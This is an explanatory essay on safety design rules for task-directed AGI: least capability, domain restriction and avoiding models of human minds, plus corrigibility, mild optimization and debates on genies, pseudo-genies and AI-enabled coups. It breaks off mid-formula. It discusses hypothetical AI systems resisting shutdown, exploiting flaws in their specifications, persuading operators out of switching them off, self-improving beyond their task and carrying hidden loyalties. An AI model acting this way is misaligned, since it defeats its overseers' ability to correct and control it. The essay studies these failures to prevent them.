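# Design rules for task-directed AGI: least capability, narrow domains and no models of human minds

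## What a task-directed AGI is and why it was proposed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and reason about roughly the full range of subjects that people can, unlike a program that only plays chess. Alignment is the problem of making such a machine pursue what people actually want from it. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes it as the problem of "creating artificially intelligent computer systems such that running them is a good idea". A task-directed AGI is one proposal for making that problem smaller. It is meant to carry out a series of limited orders, each achievable with bounded effort, while the people giving the orders do the long-range planning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, and contrasts it with a sovereign, which acts on its own to pursue broad, long-term goals.

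Arbital was an online encyclopedia, now closed, for which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote many of the pages on alignment. His term "task-directed AGI" is easy to misread. "General" describes the machine's abilities, which might span physics, engineering and medicine, while "task-directed" describes what it tries to do with them. Yudkowsky had in mind an agent that could act quite independently, so long as it stopped once it had done the task well enough, but a commenter on Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* complained that newcomers hear "task AI" and picture something with no autonomy at all.

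### One large result

The proposal assumes that one group will build the first AGI while other groups, any of which may be careless, are close behind. If the first group succeeds and then does nothing, the world is little safer. In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky therefore gives the first AGI the narrow job of carrying out the least dangerous plan that will keep the AGIs right behind it from destroying the world six months later. He doesn't argue for six months in particular, and his reasoning holds as long as the gap is too short for anyone to solve alignment in full.

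If this is right, the builders need one result and can then stop. They do not need a machine that runs the world, which would have to contain a complete account of what is good for people, and they can put off working out that account until nobody is racing. Arbital gives several reasons to think the smaller aim is easier to reach safely. The system can ask its users what they meant, provided it notices that an order is ambiguous. It needs only enough power to carry out its orders, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its work ends when the task is done. A safe description of one job, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, might also be simpler than a description of everything people value. Arbital estimates that the change might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

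Alignment researchers call the one large result a pivotal act, meaning an action that prevents later, unsafe AGIs from causing a catastrophe. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly, as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, but warns against stretching it. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not count, because the next AGI project would be just as dangerous afterwards. Arbital compares the situation to dealing through a deck of cards until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a superintelligence that goes well and a black ace is one that doesn't. Removing a few low cards does not change the chance that the first ace is red, but a pivotal card would shift the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red.

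In one stock example, the operators have an AGI that is very good at molecular engineering but cannot model human minds in any great detail. They order it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with minimal simulation error, and it works out how to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a month outside is more than eight hundred years inside. The researchers still have to solve alignment and might fail, but they would no longer be working in a race.

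A comparatively safe way to get a computer to do a job is to have it copy many examples of people doing the job well. Nobody has ever uploaded a brain, so there are no examples to copy, and the system would have to find a plan itself by searching through possibilities that no human has inspected. Most of the danger that worries Yudkowsky comes from that search.

Some people who fear unsafe AGI do not accept that a pivotal act is needed. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that humanity change course through many acts by many people and institutions. This takes more coordination, but no single group has to take the extreme risks of one enormous action. If the essay is right, there is much less reason to give a task-directed AGI world-altering work, though limits on what such a system thinks about could still be worthwhile for smaller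 jobs.

### When a task is bounded

Arbital defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with a limited amount of effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" plainly doesn't qualify, since more effort always yields more paperclips. Orders that sound limited often don't qualify either. Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice is a more instructive example, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop.

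Suppose Mickey had been careful and told the broom to finish by one o'clock. Suppose also that the broom is an expected utility maximizer, which means that it gives every outcome a number, weights the numbers by how probable the outcomes are, and takes the course of action with the highest total. Its numbers are:

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is at least 90\% full by 1 pm} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

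This looks bounded. There is one cauldron and one deadline, and a few buckets of water earn the top score. But the expected value of $U$ is just the probability that the cauldron is full, and a sensible reasoner never puts that probability at exactly 1. The broom's camera might be faulty, or its memory of the last bucket might be wrong. One more bucket makes success very slightly more probable, and so does the one after that. There is then an endless series of plans $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \ldots$, each more laborious than the last, with

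$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1] < \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_2] < \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_3] < \cdots < 1$$

and the broom prefers each plan to the one before it, up to the limit of its strength. Hence the flood.

The repair keeps $U$ the same but changes the rule for choosing a plan. The broom accepts any plan with $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \geq 0.95$, carries it out and does no more. Once a plan meets this threshold, extra effort doesn't make it count as better, so the broom can stop. This gives limited protection. A plan that floods the workshop also meets the threshold, and so does one that wrecks the world at five past one, because $U$ doesn't depend on anything that happens after the deadline. Designers would have to add further features, such as a penalty on side effects and what Yudkowsky calls mild optimization, which means looking for an adequate solution and then stopping, rather than searching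 for the best one.

Designers would also have to check the system's internal processes. A system given a bounded task might still contain a process for making its memory as efficient as possible, and that goal has no natural end. Yudkowsky later wrote that such a system should have "for" loops and no "while" loops. For example, it should list ten members of a category instead of trying to list them all, and think for five minutes instead of continuing until it succeeds. In the same text, he added knowledge to space, time and effort as things that a task should need only in limited amounts.

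### Corrigibility and Goodhart's law

Even a small task can give a machine a reason to resist its operators. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, points out that a goal like bringing the user coffee implies avoiding shutdown, since a machine that is off can't bring coffee. Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the operators. Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the idea and looked for a utility function that would produce it in an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down safely when somebody presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and pass the same behavior on to any subsystem it creates. None of the proposals they examined met all of their requirements. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, later formally defined one variant of corrigibility and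 showed that it implies appropriate shutdown and avoids harm to the user. Their work helps clarify what corrigibility is, but builders still have to get a very capable system to have it. In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, a page on the companion site to their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect corrigibility to become harder to train as systems become smarter, and note that some leading laboratories have adopted it as a goal.

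The other piece of background is Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Exam marks track understanding fairly well until a school starts paying its teachers by the marks. Similarly, the score that designers write down for an AI tracks what they want in ordinary cases, but a strong search for the highest score leads to unusual cases where it doesn't. This problem gets worse as the search gets stronger, which is a large part of the argument for mild optimization. The law also applies to human approval, since a system that searches for the plan its operators are most likely to approve may find one they approve by mistake.

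### Where the three rules come from

Yudkowsky worked out most of this on Arbital between about 2015 and 2017. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, reports that MIRI and related organizations had recently become more interested in sponsoring technical work on task-directed systems; he last edited *Minimality principle* in October 2017. Three of his proposals are rules about how much such a system should be able to think, and about what:

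1. Least capability: the first AGI should follow the plan that needs the least dangerous thinking, and so should be no more capable than that plan requires.
2. Domain restriction: the system's knowledge and search should stay within the subject that its task requires.
3. No models of human minds: the system should not represent what people think or want in more detail than an approved class of simple models allows.

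The design rules share a line of reasoning that Yudkowsky expresses in *Limited AGI*. Limiting capability means "don't run the search", whereas another safety measure might try to "make sure the search returns the correct answer". For example, an AGI that never looks for ways to influence its operators does not need a filter to catch the bad ones.

The least-capability rule comes before the others logically, if not by date, because *Minimality principle* presents the task-directed AGI itself as an idea derived from it. Yudkowsky used the domain rule there as an example. If it is dangerous for an AGI to consider strategies from every possible field when pursuing a goal, then routine work should search one field at a time, and a search across all fields should be rare, visible to the programmers and subject to their permission. The rule about minds has its own Arbital page, under the name "behaviorist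 genie", which says that an AGI following the rule would still need a solution to most of corrigibility.

When Yudkowsky wrote these pages, nobody had built an AGI, so he based his account of how one would go wrong on reasoning rather than experiments.

All three ideas return in his fiction. *Project Lawful*, which according to TV Tropes he wrote mainly with an author called Lintamande, has a hero from a planet named dath ilan. In an installment of 2022, Yudkowsky set out the principles that dath ilan's experts would follow if an emergency forced them to build a limited AI in a hurry. Even in the story they have not built it, on the grounds that anyone who makes a bomb has no right to be surprised when it goes off. The safety principles they would build in come to fourteen:

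| Principle | What it asks of the system |
|---|---|
| Taskishness | Work only on jobs with limits in space, time, knowledge and effort |
| Mild optimization | Take an adequate solution and stop searching |
| Bounded utilities and probabilities | Rate no outcome as vastly better or worse than ordinary ones; do not plan around extremely improbable events |
| Low impact | Change little beyond what the job itself has to change |
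| Myopia | Split the work into steps with short horizons |
| Separate questioners | Leave the check for long-range effects to a component that takes no part in planning |
| Conservatism | Use ordinary means wherever they will do |
| Conceptual legibility | Think in concepts that the operators could state briefly |
| Operator-looping | Hand vital pieces of thinking to the operators when they can do them |
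| Whitelisting | Draw every boundary by listing what is allowed |
| Shutdownability | Accept the off-switch, and put off-switches into every machine and plan |
| Behaviorism | Do not model other minds in predictive detail |
| Design-space separation | Stay far from any design that a small error could turn against the operators |
| Domaining | Learn only what the task needs, and search mostly within one domain |

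"Taskishness" limits the machine, and "behaviorism" (not modeling human minds) and "domaining" (keeping to narrow domains) add a second and third safeguard. Least capability is not listed as a separate principle, but it is part of most of the others.

The story adds one requirement on moral grounds, that the machine have no conscious experience. It also describes a more ambitious goal, which is to build an AI that understands corrigibility well enough to supply the safeguards its builders forgot. The experts of dath ilan think it unwise to attempt this in a hurry.

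Yudkowsky wrote the list in an afternoon. Before publishing it, he challenged readers of the forum LessWrong to write a better one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with him about much of this, replied that a list of principles was the wrong level of abstraction. He would rather ask what in a system's training or operation makes it corrigible than list the behaviors one hopes to see.

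## Genies and sovereigns: taking orders or acting on its own judgement

Every principle on dath ilan's list assumes that the machine works for somebody. Bostrom treats whether it does as a design choice. In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he sorts powerful AIs into four "castes". An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, a sovereign acts on its own judgement, and a tool is a system that was not designed to be goal-directed.

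The types describe how a system operates, regardless of how powerful it is. A pocket calculator, for example, is a narrow but superhuman oracle. In *Superintelligence 15*, her notes for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) remarks that an AI with an office job and no plans to take over the world could still be a sovereign. She suggests that two scales underlie the types: how far a system acts on a set of preferences, and how much say people keep in what it does. The two roughly trade off, since someone has to hold the goal that the work serves, and the more people direct the machine, the less it has to direct itself.

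Yudkowsky argued, in an old reply that Grace reprints, that even a machine which only answers questions needs a kind of goal if it is very capable. Such an oracle has to decide what to find out, how to use the evidence, and which of countless possible responses to give, so it must steer its own thinking toward good answers. Oracles look like the cautious choice, and people often suggest they would need no goals. They overlook the steering because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing anything.

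Holden Karnofsky made the case for tools in 2012, using Google Maps as his example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes it can change the settings and look again. Karnofsky said that such software first calculates which action would maximize some quantity, then either displays the result or carries out the action. Programmers can nearly always separate these steps, so he expected that they could also have an AGI display its results without acting on them. Bostrom replied that a tool able to solve very hard problems would need a powerful internal search in the calculation step, which might produce agent-like behavior that nobody had planned. He thought it wiser to design a safe agent from the start.

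*Superintelligence 16*, Grace's next set of notes, partly defends Karnofsky. Suppose the tool searches for a plan that would produce many paperclips if its user followed it. Such a plan scores well even if it is so repulsive that nobody would follow it, so the search doesn't favor plans that sound nice. The problem arises if the tool instead searches for the *words* that would lead to the most paperclips, because persuasive words then score higher than honest ones. The first kind of tool could still output a plan with a flaw that the user misses, but the search would not have selected the plan for hiding the flaw.

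A genie needs more access to the world than an oracle or tool. Its owners could lock it in a sealed facility, but Bostrom points out that they might then do better to ask an oracle for blueprints.

Bostrom thinks the difference between a genie and a sovereign is small. A good genie would follow the intention behind a command and not just its wording, and the more it can infer about what its owner wants, the less the owner has to say. A genie ordered to run a hospital well for thirty years would make nearly all the decisions that a sovereign would make. A designer could also build a sovereign that describes what it is about to do and waits for approval. Bostrom calls this a preview, and either type could have one. Each of his four types could more or less imitate the others, so he thinks they differ in how their builders hope to keep control, not in what they could ultimately achieve.

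Grace doubts that a preview would catch the worst mistakes. The genie can't describe the whole future in a conversation, so it has to summarize. If it has misunderstood its owner's values without knowing where, it can't tell which details the owner would object to, and it may leave those out. A preview helps when the genie is unsure whether its owner would welcome some feature of the plan. It would presumably avoid blatant errors anyway, and errors it doesn't suspect won't appear in the summary.

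### Why literal obedience is unsafe

A genie needs to go beyond the wording of its orders because the wording leaves almost everything out. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome happens. If the user connects it to a coin and specifies heads, the coin comes up heads. The user can also give different outcomes different chances of a reset, which makes some futures more likely than others. The device has no mind and only applies the formula the user enters.

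The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user is in a wheelchair and can't go in. The pump doesn't accept English, so the user holds up a photograph to identify her and sets the probability of a reset to fall as she gets farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, which counts as a very good result under the formula because it moves her far from the center.

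The pump has a Regret Button, and its makers gave a huge negative value to any future in which somebody presses it, intending to rule out outcomes the user would hate. But as the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them before they can press it. A strong enough search for futures without complaints will include those in which nobody can complain. Operators who rely on their own objections as a safety signal have the same problem, which is why Soares and colleagues asked for an agent with no incentive to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button.

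The user could forbid explosions, but then the mother falls from a second-floor window and breaks her neck. Each added rule excludes one bad outcome and leaves the others possible. The user wanted her alive, healthy, not traumatized and not stranded on a desert island, and would probably sacrifice the family dog to save her, but not another person. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than a whole human morality. He distinguishes three kinds of genie: those you can safely tell to "do what I should wish for", those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent.

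Some readers had taken the essay as a prediction that AIs would fail to understand what people value, and in 2024 he added a note denying that he had claimed this. The essay is about how much information it takes to specify human values, which matters for what goal a machine would need. A system could correctly predict that the explosion would horrify its owner and still cause it, if its goal did not depend on the owner's reaction.

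The essay seems to count against task-directed AGI. If every safe wish contains all of morality, so does a safe order to cure cancer, and the builder may as well build a sovereign. To avoid this conclusion, task-directed AGI has to rely on the third kind of genie. The Outcome Pump selects from every path that physics allows, so a small omission in the wish is fatal. The same omission has far fewer chances to cause harm when a machine selects from only a few ordinary ways of removing someone from a building. All three design rules are meant to keep a genie in or near this third class while leaving it strong enough to be worth building.

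### Why a genie might still be easier

Arbital gives four reasons for preferring a genie: it can ask questions, it can do without unlimited power, its tasks end, and one task is easier to describe than all of value. Each depends on something the builders would have to achieve first. A system that can ask questions may find nothing to ask about, as the Outcome Pump would have, since its formula was perfectly clear. The builders could in principle limit a genie's power to what its tasks require, but they would have to solve the safety problems that come with the limits, and taking orders doesn't stop a system from improving itself. An older version of the Arbital text, which survives in a revision history on LessWrong, states that "genie" does not mean "limited AI", because an agent could follow orders and have no limits on its abilities. Tasks end only if extra effort stops counting as extra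 success, which it did not do for the broom.

The 2007 essay's argument counts most against the fourth reason. Yudkowsky later answered that a genie might not need to know what its owner would count as harm. It could try to avoid needless effects and report the large effects it does expect, so that the owner can check them. It would sometimes avoid effects that nobody minded and ask about things that didn't need checking, but its builders wouldn't have to give it a definition of harm good enough to make checking unnecessary. He did not think this was simple, because a machine with a careless definition of impact could rearrange the universe to minimize "impact". But he thought it more likely than not that building a sovereign, and knowing that one had done so, would be much harder.

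He allowed that a genie might be only slightly easier to build than a sovereign. Nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, or in keeping its goals stable while it changes itself. In that case, a builder who had managed a genie would need only about one percent more effort to build a sovereign. The older Arbital text also lists, among the main arguments against genies, the worry that the reduced difficulty may be an illusion. Partly for this reason, Yudkowsky advises people to think about sovereigns first, write down every problem that comes up, and then check whether a particular genie design really makes each one easier. People who begin with genies tend to drop problems from the list too early.

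### The pseudo-genie

Paul Christiano thought the benefit was small and the drawbacks large. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in the comments on Arbital's page at the end of 2015. Christiano was working on what he called act-based agents, which choose each action by predicting what a person would want or approve of in the short term. Both a genie and an act-based agent get their short-term objectives from people, but the genie asks for them, while the act-based agent mostly predicts the answer. Christiano thought the genie's only advantage was that it could not predict wrongly.

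Christiano argued that the genie has a severe disadvantage because a person has to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision. Grace had already noted that this could be slow, and that closely supervised AIs might lose out to more autonomous ones. Christiano thought the problem could be far worse, because people in a complicated world will need AI advice to make their decisions. If the advisers are also genies, they will need people to make decisions for them, and those people will need advisers too. Suppose each decision requires three more at the next level down. Five levels down there are $3^5 = 243$ decisions, and ten levels down there are 59,049. A society might be able to supply a hundred times as much human effort, but not effort that multiplies at every level.

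His remedy was a machine that he called a pseudo-genie. Start with any genie that behaves safely when people are involved. Find every point at which it would consult a person or give one the chance to step in. At each point the pseudo-genie calls the person with some small probability $q$, and otherwise predicts what the person would have said and carries on as if they had said it:

$$\text{answer used} = \begin{cases} h & \text{with probability } q \\ \hat{h} & \text{with probability } 1-q \end{cases}$$

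Here $h$ is the person's real answer and $\hat{h}$ is the prediction. With $q = 0.01$, a project that would have needed 10,000 consultations needs about 100. If $\hat{h} = h$ every time, the pseudo-genie does exactly what the genie would have done.

Christiano's weak claim, which follows almost directly, is that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed catastrophically too. Since no predictor is always accurate, he added a strong claim, under which small errors should not add up to disaster. If the person behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if the original genie would have, or if it makes a prediction that is *obviously and badly* wrong.

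Christiano expected this because the failures that worried both men are those in which a capable machine ends up pursuing goals that nobody gave it. Getting someone's wishes slightly wrong doesn't usually cause that. It leads to something closer to an ordinary mistake, such as an order the person would not quite have given. Predicting that Christiano would not give an order that foreseeably kills him doesn't require a complete theory of human value. He thought that losing control of one's own machines was about as easy to recognize as dying, and that one person's normal understanding of another was already far more than the argument required. He left one gap. A pseudo-genie might come to believe that it was in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence was about to replace the human, and might then predict very strange orders.

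Yudkowsky (2015) accepted most of the weak claim, provided the person really would have given the same answers. Someone consulted on only one question in a hundred might lack the knowledge of the project they would have gained from answering the other 99, and so might answer differently. His more important reservation was that most genies worth building could not reliably predict people when it mattered most. He agreed that a genie that could do so would take relatively little extra work to convert into a sovereign.

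Yudkowsky offered a thought experiment against the strong claim. A human can look inside ten barrels, but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth contains white balls. The AI predicts "red", and the human is appalled. The prediction is reasonable given the AI's evidence, but obviously and badly wrong to the person who can see into the barrel. The contents of the barrels stand for parts of human judgment that past answers don't determine, however intelligently a machine studies them. Christiano's phrase therefore needs to mean obvious *to the human*, and the machine may be unable to tell beforehand when it is about to make such an error. Yudkowsky regarded this possible mismatch as the reason to keep consulting people.

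Yudkowsky also showed how small errors could accumulate. Suppose that in each round of commands, a person has about a 1% chance of giving an important warning, independent of the other rounds. A predictor that always chooses the likeliest answer is right 99% of the time but never gives the warning. The person would give it at least once in 100 rounds with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$, and almost certainly in 1,000. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a person who had stayed silent for 99 rounds would be nearly certain to speak in the hundredth, so predicting silence there would be a large and visible error. He answered that a predictor that models people imperfectly could make this error anyway, and that there might be no such round, only a slow decline over a million rounds. A pseudo-genie could avoid most of this problem by sampling its predictions at random in the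 right proportions, but it would need accurate probabilities for something it has rarely or never observed.

They also disagreed about what such a system would optimize for. Yudkowsky predicted that any fully specified version of Christiano's design would turn out to search for proposals that the operator would approve by mistake. Christiano said that his predictor would predict the orders a person would give, and that nobody should ever let a machine optimize plans to get past it. His design does differ from the Regret Button in this way, if the builders can keep the prediction separate from the optimization of plans. Neither man had a complete design to test these claims on at the time.

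Christiano established that human involvement does not make a genie safe in some way no predictor could match, because a perfect predictor of the human's answers would give the same safety for a fraction of the labor. Yudkowsky agreed, as long as a "good enough" predictor meant one that was actually accurate and not merely reasonable given the data. They still disagreed on a factual question, which was how well the AIs that people ought to build can predict human answers in situations unlike any those AIs have seen. This was partly due to a deeper difference in outlook. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a space shuttle in which one faulty seal destroys everything, and suspected that Christiano did not feel the same dread about small defects.

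A pseudo-genie needs a very good model of its operators, which the design rule against modeling human minds forbids. The builders of a genie that follows the rule would have to put in the full amount of human time. Christiano also doubted that a machine could carry out instructions properly unless it could predict its user about as well as a pseudo-genie would. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of machine-made burritos on society.

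### Who gives the orders

Even a genie that works perfectly will follow bad orders from its owners, a risk the pseudo-genie argument leaves out. Arbital calls this moral hazard and names it as the obvious disadvantage of task-directed AGI. Users of such a system face temptation with every order, whereas the makers of a sovereign face their strongest temptation while building it, when they may not yet have any special power over other people. In the brain-uploading example, the operators would still have a machine with extraordinary skill in molecular engineering once the fifty uploaded researchers were running, and nothing in the design would make them switch it off.

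This is one reason why Bostrom, when he compared his four types, thought their order of safety was less obvious than it looks. According to one reader's notes on the chapter, he listed oracles and genies as sources of great power for their operators, with little protection against foolish use. Nobody can hijack a sovereign once it is running, and its builders could choose its goals without knowing what position they would hold afterwards. Building an oracle instead doesn't solve the problem, because its owners could also use it selfishly or destructively, as Stuart Armstrong observes in *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*. One member of Grace's reading group, the science writer Clay Farris Naff, concluded that a machine should have some autonomy, at least enough to refuse a genocidal command.

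Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this worry in more detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and others, and some coups have failed because those people refused. An AI workforce that could do the same jobs would remove this obstacle. The paper describes several ways it could happen. A head of state or a company executive could insist on systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that later spread through an army or a government. Or a few people at a leading developer could keep the strongest abilities to themselves. The paper recommends that developers train their systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit those systems for hidden loyalties, and give several parties access to the most powerful ones.

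No coup of this sort has happened, and the argument is a forecast, but it does not depend on any failure of alignment. Obedience makes a genie safe from its operators' point of view, and would also make it useful for a coup. The ability to carry out a pivotal act raises the same problem, since a group that can stop every rival AGI project in the world can probably do much else.

### Where developers draw the line

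Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, put their ideal system very close to the obedient end. They would train a model whose one overriding goal is to empower its principal (the person or group it works for) to understand, guide, correct and shut it down. It would have no other values of its own to defend. It would protect itself from damage only to preserve a tool for its principal, and an order to shut down would immediately override this. They also suggest that the goal might reinforce itself, because a system with this goal would help its principal find its flaws.

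In Potham and Harms's examples, a corrigible system asked for coffee checks that the cup won't burn anyone and that nobody will mind, then brings the coffee. When the principal tells it to throw away all the food in the pantry, it should do so. If it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank instead, it has failed, because it is pursuing something other than the principal's control. Potham and Harms also count it as incorrect behavior when the system refuses an order for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and offers accurate history instead.

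They don't want anyone to publish such pamphlets, so they call for other protections, including certified principals, audits, review boards, legal liability, and technical limits on certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands. The technical limits fit awkwardly with the rest, because a limit that the system itself cares about would be a second goal. The limit would have to come from a filter or some other mechanism outside the system's motives, and whoever controls that mechanism could remove it. The paper is a research agenda and contains no results. They plan to test training methods on models of 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to see whether the property holds in larger models. All of their methods require the system to maintain some understanding of its principal, so this proposal does not avoid human models either.

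The companies that sell AI models have settled on mixtures of genie and sovereign. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. In 2025, OpenAI added that a model should have no objectives beyond those that follow from its legitimate instructions. In particular, it should not treat surviving, accumulating computing power or enforcing morality as ends in themselves. When a model works independently on a long job, the people in charge should agree the job's scope with it, including a time at which it must stop until somebody renews its permission. This resembles a genie with bounded tasks, although OpenAI's top-level rules also require the model to refuse certain orders from developers and users.

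Anthropic gives its models more of a character of their own. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, the company decides against training an AI to care only about conforming to an outside authority, because such an AI would have no other ethics to fall back on if it rejected that authority. It also decides against an AI that simply acts on its own best judgment, because nobody can yet verify whether the AI's values and judgment deserve that much trust. Claude is supposed to have good values but, for now, to place an even higher priority on not undermining human oversight. It may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it must not lie to its overseers, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic admits that this middle position is messier than either extreme and carries some of the risks of both.

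In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that a coup has always needed, and to refuse to help with a seizure of power even if the request comes from Anthropic. Potham and Harms would count that refusal as a failure of corrigibility. But Claude must not resist retraining, so someone who gained control of the training process could train the reluctance out of the model and ask again. Other people would have to watch the training process to prevent this.

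## Using the least capable system that suffices

The people overseeing a model's training have less to fear if the finished model can do little harm, whoever uses it. A less capable system also has fewer ways to go wrong by itself, which is Yudkowsky's reason for the minimality principle, or "Principle of Least Everything". He assumes that around the time of the first AGI, each small increase in a system's power adds a little danger, so its builders should stop adding power once it can do the one job they need.

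Builders should prefer the plan that needs the least dangerous thinking from the AGI. Some kinds of thought that the job requires may still be dangerous, such as a search for strategies across every field at once, and the AGI should run as few of these as possible. Suppose a project involves a hundred design decisions, only three of which need such a search, and each search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going badly wrong. Running only those three searches carries a risk of about 0.3%, while running one for every decision by default carries a risk of $1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$.

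### Dangerous thinking and dangerous actions

The minimality principle ranks plans by how much thinking they require. It can therefore favor a plan that a safety inspector at an ordinary laboratory would consider more dangerous because of physical hazards such as toxins, explosives or untested machines.

Suppose a group is considering two plans to stop careless AGI projects. Under the engineering plan, its AGI designs the brain scanner described earlier, and the operators build it in a sealed laboratory. This involves untested molecular machinery and, eventually, living brains. Under the political plan, the AGI writes speeches, memos and private letters that persuade the major governments to ban AGI projects. Only text leaves the building under this plan, so the inspector would probably prefer it.

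But to write letters that work, the system has to predict how particular ministers, their rivals and their voters will react, then search for sentences that change their minds. This search draws on psychology, law, economics and party politics. It scores each draft by whether it convinces people, and a false draft can do that as well as a true one. A system that can talk a minister into a ban can probably also talk its operators out of switching it off. If its goal contains a mistake, they will be looking for it with the help of an expert persuader. Designing the scanner requires very hard thinking about molecules, but it doesn't require persuading anyone, and a design mistake is more likely to show up as a machine that fails in bench tests.

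Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects AGI to kill everyone, counts a system as dangerous if it is smart enough to treat people as machinery to manipulate and has any two-way contact with them, or if it can build nanotechnology and has permission to do so. The engineering plan is therefore also dangerous by his standards, and the principle favors it only as the less dangerous option.

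The setting of a plan matters because it changes what the system has to reason about. A device in a sealed room faces far fewer unexpected situations than one in the open world. Yudkowsky's usual benchmark for a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI systems. He says he doesn't advocate this, partly because the nanomachines carrying it out would have to find the chips in an enormously complicated open world, which would make the system needlessly hard to align.

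The principle doesn't provide a way to measure how dangerous a kind of thinking is. The comparison above is fairly easy because political persuasion combines a search across many fields with detailed prediction of people. It would be harder to choose between a year of narrow engineering search and an hour of search across ten fields. Physical risk also remains, since an accident with molecular machinery could kill people even if the AGI had done exactly as it was told. The ranking makes sense if errors in the AGI's thinking are by far the larger danger, as Yudkowsky believes.

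### Budgets and adequate answers

Inside the system, the rule limits individual searches. For example, a process that designs a valve might examine at most 1,000 candidates, return the first one that meets the specification, and report failure if none does. It cannot raise the limit itself.

The search budget matters because a longer search is more likely to find a candidate that exploits a flaw in the specification. Suppose one candidate in ten million does this and so gets an excellent score. A search of 1,000 candidates has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one. A search of a billion will almost certainly include about a hundred, and will probably choose one. Each doubling of the number of candidates adds one bit of selection pressure, so choosing the best of 1,000 applies about 10 bits and choosing the best of a billion about 30.

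Arbital's *Mild optimization* uses the example of an order to paint one car pink to illustrate the behavior designers want. The system paints the car and stops, because it isn't trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. The threshold rule that stopped the broom accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. It allows this behavior but doesn't guarantee it, because a plan with a score of 0.99999999 also passes. So does a plan in which the system replaces itself with a maximizer, since the maximizer will certainly get the car painted.

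In Arbital's terms, a system that accepts any adequate plan is "reflectively consistent" but not "reflectively stable". It can approve building another system like itself, but it may just as readily approve building one that maximizes. This can happen without the system rewriting itself. Even a thermostat is an optimizer in the sense that it pushes one part of the world toward a particular state, so a system that builds devices is constantly creating other optimizers. Ordinary reasoning also has many points where taking the top-ranked option is just as easy as taking a random good one. Arbital adds that a sufficiently clever person who wanted to avoid hard work might build an AGI to do it for them. A useful measure of effort therefore has to include the effort of whatever the system builds or sets in motion, and nobody has such a measure.

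Budgets have a similar problem, because more computing power and skill help with almost any job. A system that is working out how to do its job will therefore keep coming across the option of increasing its own abilities. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky says that designers would presumably have to block this option in many places. Many people have suggested limiting a machine's ambition by leaving out "drive" or "emotion". Yudkowsky objects that this doesn't fit the standard picture of an expected utility maximizer, which has no separate drive to remove and can take a task too far without one.

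Mild optimization also helps with the penalty on side effects. A system that tries as hard as possible to reduce its side effects will search through bizarre plans to reduce them a little more, and will find any flaw in the definition of a side effect. A milder search is less likely to find those flaws. Mildness isn't enough by itself, because a solution that took little effort to find could still turn the galaxies into pink cars. Arbital recommends combining a small goal, a penalty on side effects and a mild search. It also warns designers not to leave a known flaw in one of these because they expect the others to make up for it.

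### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, worked out a precise version of mild optimization in 2015. Her quantilizer is a rule for choosing actions that takes three inputs. The base distribution $\gamma$ gives every possible action a probability, such as the probability that a person doing the task would take it. The utility function $U$ scores the actions. The fraction $q$, between 0 and 1, sets how selective the rule is.

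The quantilizer sorts the actions by $U$ and goes down the list from the top until the probabilities under $\gamma$ add up to $q$. It then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With $q = 0.1$, it behaves like a person on one of the best tenth of their attempts, as judged by $U$. With $q = 1$, it simply imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it turns into a maximizer. The probability that it takes action $a$ is

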